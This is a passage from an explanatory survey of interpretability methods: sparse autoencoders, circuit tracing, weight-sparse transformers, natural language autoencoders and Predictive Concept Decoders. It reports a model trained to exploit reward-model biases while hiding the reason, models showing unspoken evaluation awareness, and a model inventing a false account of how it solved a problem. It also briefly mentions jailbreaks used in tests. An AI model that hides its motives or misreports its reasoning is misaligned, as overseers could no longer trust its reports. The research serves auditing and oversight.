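Nanda replied, mainly on practical grounds, that if usefulness is the reason to work on SAEs, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He also argued that a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better than DeepMind's SAEs did. But he agreed that researchers could choose much better tasks, and he leaned towards making discovery and hypothesis generation the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments against this.

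### SAEs as a form of clustering

In the comments on the post by Smith and colleagues, someone writing as a member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs with clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. Such methods are useful for a first look at a model or dataset, but their results are uneven, with odd gaps and boundaries that a person has to correct. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably work better. The commenter was unsure whether SAEs were even the best way to generate hypotheses, since some alternatives need no access to the model's internals and no expensive training beforehand.

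Marks agreed with most of this and connected the disappointment with SAEs to enumerative safety, a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. People who had hoped for such an account had good reason to think less of SAEs. Marks had not hoped for one, and argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

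Marks guessed, however, that discovering unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value, and that most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when researchers have no data that isolates the part they care about. For example, researchers may know that a classifier relies on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies, but lack labelled examples that separate gender from profession. With an SAE, they can read the latents and remove the ones about gender.

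Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also does well on this task, which made the result less impressive. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often in practice, because researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

Reconstruction error is also a more serious problem here than for discovery. Removing the gender latents leaves behind any gender information in the error, so the classifier may still use it. Researchers could discard the error too, but they would then lose everything else in it.

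### The question-mark latent

The question-mark example above resembles a real case. While preparing the harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated the harmful HarmBench prompts from the harmless Alpaca ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found questions only in Alpaca, since the harmful examples were all instructions. The SAEs also helped them find other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and they removed these before comparing the probes.

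They are not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan, reports similar results on such faults using simple methods that need no SAE.

The discovery needed only one latent to indicate where to look, and the prompts then confirmed it. It did not require a complete dictionary, or a concept of question marks in the model itself. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE need not come from the model a researcher plans to probe. An SAE for Gemma 2 could expose faults in data intended for a larger model, because the faults are in the data. This makes the method more convenient, but it also means that the success provides little evidence about whether SAEs can reveal what a model is thinking.

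### Discovering a concept and detecting one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that, as a general rule, SAEs have done badly at acting on known concepts and well at discovering unknown ones. Probing, steering and unlearning start with a concept the researcher wants to act on, while discovery starts with a question and looks for concepts that answer it. Many good methods exist for acting on a known concept, but few can produce a list of precise candidates when nobody knows what to look for.

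One of their two main examples is HypotheSAEs, a method the same five researchers described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Given news headlines and the number of clicks each received, it looks for concepts that predict clicks. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines (lists of numbers that each represent a whole text), selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" then becomes a hypothesis to test.

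On artificial datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs beat the other methods by at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the right answers and avoiding wrong ones. On real data, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods such as topic modelling or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that SAEs found differences between datasets for one-half to one-eighth of the cost of using a language model, and found unexpected correlations more reliably.

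Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent is less of a problem for discovery. Suppose 5 percent of headlines are about protests, and people click on 30 percent of these but only 20 percent of the others. Suppose also that the SAE's protest latent is active on a random 60 percent of the protest headlines and on no others.

| Use of the latent | Perfect latent | Latent that misses 40% |
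|---|---|---|
| Detection: share of protest headlines found | 100% | 60% |
| Discovery: difference in click rate | 10 points | 9.8 points |

The headlines the protest latent misses join a much larger group and hardly change that group's average, so a researcher would still notice that protests attract clicks. (These numbers are invented, and absorption would make the misses less random.) The researcher can then label some headlines by hand and check the hypothesis without the SAE. This check can only catch wrong hypotheses, so it doesn't help if the dictionary has no protest latent and the researcher never forms the hypothesis.

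The rule is a good guide but has exceptions in both directions. Kantamneni and colleagues matched SAEs with simpler methods at spotting an accidental pattern in a dataset, which is a discovery task. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs matched or beat the baselines at finding texts with a given property, a task that starts from a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that the distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones. *Position*, the 2026 conference version, kept the claim but dropped "cleanly".

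### Circuit tracing and error nodes

The other main example comes from Anthropic, and it concerns the inside of a model. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, presented a way to follow the steps by which a model arrives at its next token. They used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP sublayer there and in every later layer. Write x for the residual stream, y for an MLP's output, and ℓ and m for layers:

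```
latents:         a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)
reconstruction:  ŷ_ℓ = sum over m ≤ ℓ of  W_dec,m→ℓ · a_m
error:           e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ
```

If researchers replace all the MLPs with these reconstructions, the resulting replacement model consists of latents and the original attention layers. Its errors compound from layer to layer. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents and predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or was at least 80 percent confident.

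To study a particular prompt, they therefore run the original model, record the error at each layer and token, and add it to the replacement model as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the errors, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Suppose a latent receives 5 units of input from earlier latents, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node. The unit from the token comes directly from the prompt, and a researcher can trace the 5 from latents further back, but not the 2 from the error node.

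Small gaps add up over several steps. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, a researcher can trace 64 percent of the influence back through two steps and 51 percent through three. Ameisen and colleagues found that, in a representative graph from the small model, latents and tokens accounted for 80 percent of the input to important nodes, but only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With ordinary transcoders, which each serve one layer, the figures were 78 and 37 percent. Paths through those graphs tend to be longer, which probably explains why so much less of the influence could be traced to the prompt when the share of input explained was nearly the same.

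Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model at the time. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent with an average of 235 active latents, compared with 11.5 percent and an average of 88 for the small model.

### What tracing found, and how often

Even with that much error, the method produced some specific and surprising findings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" through an intermediate step, "Texas", and also by a more direct path. To check this, they suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

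They also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise, finding a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Instead, latents for candidate words such as "rabbit" were active before that line began. Changing these latents at that point changed the word at the end of the line, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. Defenders of partial reconstruction have this kind of result in mind, where the transcoder led the researchers to a hypothesis they had not expected and an experiment on the original model confirmed it.

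Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That success rate is quite good for generating hypotheses, since a researcher can move on to another prompt, but it would be poor for anyone who needed an explanation of one particular prompt.

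Reconstruction error is only one reason for the failures. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so on a multiple-choice question they may show that the model copied the letter B without showing how it recognised B as the right answer. A transcoder can also reproduce the model's outputs while computing them differently. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts, and reducing the reconstruction error would not necessarily prevent them.

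Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled text and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They note that the prompt was unlike typical text and that the transcoder would probably do badly on it, but attackers have good reason to write such prompts.

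Graphs with gaps can be useful for more than discovery. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, a classifier trained on the structure of such graphs could predict errors in a model's reasoning. The patterns that predicted errors differed across kinds of task, and the researchers corrected some of the errors by changing individual transcoder latents.

### Why discovery cannot show that a danger is absent

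The poems also show why finding no latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no latents for the planned words.

Suppose the same uncertainty applied to deception. A researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is being deceptive on some prompt. If it is, the dictionary has an even chance of showing this, and it never gives a false alarm. When no deception latent is active:

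```
chance of deception = (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%
```

The search has only about halved the risk. If it had a 99 percent chance of showing deception, finding nothing would reduce the risk to about 0.1 percent. Nobody knows the real chance for deception, and an estimate from ordinary text could be much too high for unusual prompts. A better reconstruction would help only if it captured the relevant concept, and even then the researcher would have to recognise the latent.

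Someone who needs assurance about a model therefore needs other evidence. Potts, who is otherwise enthusiastic about interpretability, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that the field still had no success story in AI safety. In the near term, Potts would assess a model's risks with large amounts of adversarial behavioural testing. But Potts expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, and would invest in interpretability now to prepare for that.

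## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Transluce developed next

Between November 2025 and May 2026, three organisations published alternatives to the SAE. OpenAI trained small models that are themselves easier to read. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, trained a system to answer questions about a model from its activations. Anthropic replaced the list of latents with paragraphs of English. All three methods lose something, but only Anthropic's measures this loss mainly as the difference between an activation and its reconstruction.

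### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

An SAE looks for sparse structure in the activations of a finished model. OpenAI's researchers instead made the weights sparse, meaning the numbers that connect a model's parts, and they did so during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero. (The lead author, Leo Gao, had also led the 2024 work on the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.)

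With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many places. The researchers object that dictionary methods hide computations in the dictionary that nobody fully understands, so a circuit built from latents may partly reflect the dictionary rather than the model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also contrasts the work with reading a model's written reasoning, which is useful now but may not stay reliable.

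To see whether sparsity helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some code. For each task, they pruned the network to the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing everything else at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

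One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals for each token, one for whether it is a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies that mark's second signal.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. In outline:

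```
depth signal ≈ opening brackets / tokens so far
```

The formula predicts that the model will make mistakes on long lists, because the signal from each opening bracket weakens as the number of tokens grows. Two opening brackets give a signal of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, and the full model did fail to close them properly, as did dense models of similar ability. This is a good result for the method, because the circuit predicted behaviour outside the examples used to find it.

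Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues made the model wider and held the number of nonzero weights constant, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. However, they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes this as still difficult. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train a frontier model this way. They hope to reach about the level of GPT-3 and learn which patterns to look for in larger models.

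Studying a sparse model directly requires no dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error, but the model is less capable than a dense one. The error returns when researchers try to explain an existing dense model. To do this, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They point out that each bridge can be seen as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. Training penalises both the squared error of the translation and the damage to the dense model's predictions.

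In two early tests, researchers changed one value in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's output moved in the expected direction both times, steeply in the quotation mark test and less steeply in the other. Two successful edits give little evidence of how much of the dense model's computation the sparse model captures.

### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

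A neuron or weight with a clear role in one task may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this for single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

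About 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a short rule that reliably passed on ten new pieces of text, as did 10 percent in another sparse model, 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture as the second, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the results on a single new text. Sparsity evidently helps a lot, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no short rule that reliably passes on ten texts.

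The pruning step can also produce circuits that do not do what the full model does. A later replication on models trained on simple stories found some circuits like this, although it mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, and the circuits again looked readable. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and all the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman. The full model also did well when both people were of the same sex, so it must have been tracking the right person. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely on those sentences, as one would expect if they had picked the opposite of the other person's sex.

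Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can apparently assemble a mechanism that the full model never uses.

The replication set the removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average value. This made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful. The finding is stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Still, a circuit can perform its task with very little error yet misrepresent how the model works, much as an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong latents.

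### Gao's defence of full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao gives two reasons to want more than methods that work on today's tasks. First, understanding a mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to switching to a debugger after trying to find a bug by printing a few values at a time. Second, future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

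Gao also argues that ambitious work has good measures of progress. In one test, researchers would replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and check whether the model still performs as well. In another, called causal scrubbing, they would check whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour. Every method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions and make them stricter over time. Gao considers an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 a realistic next goal.

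These tests resemble the downstream loss gap but are more demanding. They have the same weakness, because nobody knows what score would be enough to rule out scheming.

One commenter objected that no one can fully understand a model because it absorbs more detail from the world than a person can hold. Even answering one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter thought a looser standard of evidence might be achievable, though self-repair makes even that hard in practice, and doubted that the result would still count as "ambitious". The commenter still liked most of the research Gao was defending and wanted it to continue.

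Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods may eventually stop being useful. If developers find a warning signal in a model and then select or train models to avoid it, the resulting models may still have the problem but hide it. The commenter argued that deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause and might be harder for a model to evade. This argument depends on having enough time, and the commenter thought it plausible that there would be more than a few years and that AI could automate much of the work.

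The objection about hidden structure seems right if the goal is a guarantee. It is the same problem as failing to reconstruct a tenth of an activation, but across the whole network. It weakens Gao's debugging argument much less, because an engineer can find a fault without understanding every line of a program.

### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of an autoencoder but changed what lies in the middle. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser (AV) turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor (AR) has to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

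```
text:             z = AV(x)
reconstruction:   x̂ = AR(z)
reward for AV:    −‖x − x̂‖²
```

Anthropic's researchers wanted a method that needs no labels and produces readable text. An SAE needs no labels, but its fixed dictionary may have gaps, and someone still has to interpret the latents. Models trained to answer questions about activations produce readable text, but they need training examples with known answers. An NLA produces ordinary prose and needs no such answers.

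The reward doesn't require the prose to make sense, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. During the main training, they also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The initial training recovers 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

Many SAEs do better by that measure, including the ones discussed earlier that explained 85 percent of the variance. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic first rescales every activation to the same length. Still, an NLA leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, so its appeal has to come from the text. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide when comparing NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a larger error throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models,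 but it did best on four of five tests of how informative its text was.

To check that the text reflects something the model uses, the researchers returned to the rhyming couplet about a rabbit. At the end of the first line, the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed the text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the original activation:

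```
new activation = x + s · (AR(edited text) − AR(original text))
```

The constant s sets the strength of the change. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though only about half the attempts worked cleanly. Like SAE steering on the original activation, this procedure keeps the part of the activation that the text did not capture. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its behaviour. Reconstruction error may be one reason. The choice of layer may be another, since full replacement did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

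### The hidden-motive test

Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned of 52 such biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

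According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with NLAs found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data. Without NLAs it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but it lacked one for the concept that mattered here, the general idea of a reward-model bias.

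A success rate of 12 to 15 percent is still modest, and the set-up helped the NLA in two ways. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias, and the general motive never appeared in the output of an NLA trained at a later layer. They also made the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study. A real auditor would have that model too, so the advantage is legitimate, but it leaves some doubt about whether the verbaliser got the motive from the activation or from its own training.

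The researchers have also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. On a test that gave Claude chances to take destructive actions while coding, the NLA's text suggested awareness in 16 percent of cases, although Claude never expressed any. The figure was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and below 1 percent in ordinary user conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if the text for any of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test, so the percentages would change with a different sample size. The percentages are more useful for comparisons, and they fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

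### Invented explanations

NLAs often produce false claims. In the rabbit example, the text quoted phrases about a white jacket that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more reliable if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by other means. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked against the prompt, as quotations can.

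Reconstruction can reward false text because the reconstructor only needs a recognisable clue. Suppose the verbaliser names a particular Korean king whenever a passage concerns the history of the Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to turn that name into an activation for Joseon history, so the text scores well even if the passage never mentions the king. Šekrst and Geld's main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that the training tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation faithfully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result consistent with this objection, in which text from a closely related method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

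Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which creates some pressure towards truth. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over time, though Anthropic's researchers had thought this pressure might reduce it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that the text became more informative but less reliable. A combined index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose as the variance explained rose (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96).

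In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. These figures may overstate the errors. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the source neither stated nor implied it, so even a correct statement about what the model expected to come next could count as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues also show that this kind of reconstruction can fail to reward true information. With activations scaled to length 1, the best possible reconstruction from a text has an average squared error of:

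```
lowest error = 2 − 2 · ‖average of the activations that fit the text‖
```

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average is zero, so the lowest error is 2. A text that correctly says "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the text earns no reward. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps remove the noise, which "horizontal" does. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the rise in unsupported claims, though it can still reward an invented detail that happens to help remove the noise.

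Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that better reconstruction did not always make the output more useful. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested whether the NLAs' text revealed facts that the model reported poorly when asked, such as when a book was written. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the scores for historical period and mathematical reasoning fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Scores for finding a secret word or an artificially inserted concept kept rising for most of training.

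The researchers suggest that later training replaces information useful to an auditor with information that helps rebuild the activation. They reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy for the last 50 steps, but the text became vague when they did this throughout training. An NLA also writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

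### Anthropic's continuing use of SAEs

Anthropic still uses SAEs alongside NLAs. In one investigation, when a rigged calculator returned 492, Opus 4.6 ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's output suggested that the model had already worked out the answer itself, and the researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs built from SAE latents.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" for characterising behaviours that matter for safety. Researchers typically start from a worrying transcript, look for important latents, then use them to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. The two practical problems the update names are that even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations to interpret, and that many of these concern syntax or word choice. It does not list reconstruction error among them.

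A possible remedy is to average the activations over a whole conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages. With an L0 of 64, a 500-token turn would then give 64 active latents to read instead of up to 32,000. In one example, a model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

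A judge model preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But they were less reliable for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74 percent accuracy compared with 95 percent. Averaging discards detail, so Anthropic is accepting a larger loss of information to make the result easier to read. Anthropic describes these findings as preliminary.

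### Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, stopped using reconstruction as the goal. Their system has an encoder, which reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder, which is a slightly modified copy of the model under study. The decoder sees only the concepts and has to predict text:

```
concepts:   c = TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)
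passed on:  x′ = W_emb · c
loss:       −Σ log p(next token | x′, tokens so far)
```

The first two lines are almost the same as a TopK SAE. The third doesn't compare x′ with x, so the encoder isn't directly penalized for discarding part of an activation. In training, the model under study reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder receives the model's activations on the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. Transluce then trains the decoder to answer questions about the model's assumptions, such as what job a user has. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many questions.

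Huang and colleagues wanted to automate interpretability. They argue that predicting behaviour is a natural training goal because researchers can check the predictions. A companion post, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, explicitly presents the approach as a response to both Nanda's pragmatic vision and Gao's ambitious one. It argues that the trained assistant would understand the model as fully as Gao hopes, while people would judge the assistant on questions with checkable answers. The post also gives sparsity the more modest purpose of providing concepts that people can inspect, whether or not those concepts undo superposition.

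The results were mixed for the concepts and better for the answers. The concepts had higher automated interpretability scores than SAE latents when there was little training data, but SAEs with 50 active latents overtook them with more data, because the concepts' scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens. SAEs trained on the model's predictions levelled off too, so the cause seems to be the prediction goal, which Huang and colleagues suspect is too easy to satisfy.

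In one test of the decoder's answers, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question about prime numbers and a "top-secret" hint containing the answer. When they asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever method, but the decoder often revealed the hint. In another test, the researchers used jailbreaks to get dangerous instructions from the model and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. For a jailbreak disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful request half the time, while every other method did so less than 30 percent of the time.

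Transluce's concepts still lost information. For a more complicated jailbreak, giving the decoder the full activation more than tripled its success, even though it had not been trained on full activations. Google DeepMind had measured the same kind of loss with a probe on reconstructions. On questions about users, however, using the sparse concepts worked better than using the full activation after enough training. When the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations, an SAE's latents were more often directly relevant to it than Transluce's concepts were. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying activations.

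Users can inspect the concepts behind a surprising answer. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. That concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it may be active on many harmless prompts too, which weakens this evidence. A case about decimals is more convincing. According to the decoder's output, the model was thinking of dates when it judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, and earlier work had corrected this mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

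### Where each method puts its error

| Method | Main form of the error | What researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Lost capability | Loss compared with a dense model, and the circuit's predictions on new inputs |
| Natural language autoencoders | Missing or false wording | Variance explained, and claims about the input text |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Missing or wrong predictions | The model's actual behaviour |

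Lost capability is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can see it before using the model. But the readable model loses so much capability that people will use a different one, and explaining that one reintroduces a translation error.

False explanations from an NLA are probably most dangerous for someone looking for deception. When an SAE's dictionary lacks a concept, the researcher gets no explanation for it, but an NLA can give a fluent, mistaken one. An NLA can also name a motive that no SAE latent represents, as it did in the auditing game, so a careful auditor may reasonably accept the risk of a false explanation when looking for leads.

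Errors in prediction are easier to catch because answers can be checked against the model's behaviour. However, Transluce's encoder learns mainly from how well the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens of web text. If a model had a deceptive plan that didn't affect those tokens, training would do little to make the encoder learn a concept for it.

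## Whether the error shrinks with scale, and what it contains

The obvious way to reduce the error is to train wider SAEs, but optimists and critics disagree about how far that would help. In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) listed four possible reasons for SAEs' imperfect results. Researchers may be bad at training them, or may allow too few latents to be active. Part of the activation may be dense, meaning it is present on many tokens and hard to express with a few latents. Or the basic assumptions may be wrong. None of these is simply a shortage of latents, so measuring how the error changes with width can help show whether adding more would be enough.

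### A power law plus a constant

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. They fitted this formula to the error each SAE reached once training had converged, where n is the number of latents, k is the number active on each token, and the error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

```
error(n, k)  =  A(k) · n^(−a(k))  +  B(k)
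error(n, 32) ≈  1.49 · n^(−0.163) +  0.20
```

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k, so it predicts error that a wider dictionary will never remove. The table shows what their published coefficients give for k = 32. (The last two rows lie far beyond the sizes they trained.)

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
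| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Halving even the part of the error that shrinks takes about 70 times as many latents. Quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the constant part only from 0.20 to 0.18.

Gao and colleagues were unsure whether the formula should include a constant, but adding one made it fit much better. They guessed that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional vectors, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, report the fitted exponents as 0.04 for the noise and about 0.26 for the real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents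 for the activations and more than 30 million times as many for the noise. The error from a noise component would therefore look constant at any practical SAE size.

The constant can't hold at every size, because an SAE with unlimited latents could have a latent for every possible activation. It describes trained SAEs over the range of sizes tested, and an extremely slow decline would produce the same curve. Whether the error is constant or declining very slowly matters little for deciding whether to pay for a wider SAE, but it matters a lot for understanding what activations are made of.

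### Splitting the error in two

The constant in Gao's formula led Engels and colleagues to study the error vector itself, in work first posted in October 2024. They used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of every passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

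Their main regression looks for the matrix M that best predicts the error from the original activation (leaving out a constant vector):

```
error:            e = x − x̂
linear part:      M · x
nonlinear part:   e − M · x
nonlinear FVU:    1 − R²(x, x̂ + M · x)
```

R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains. The last line gives the share of the activation still unexplained after adding the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction.

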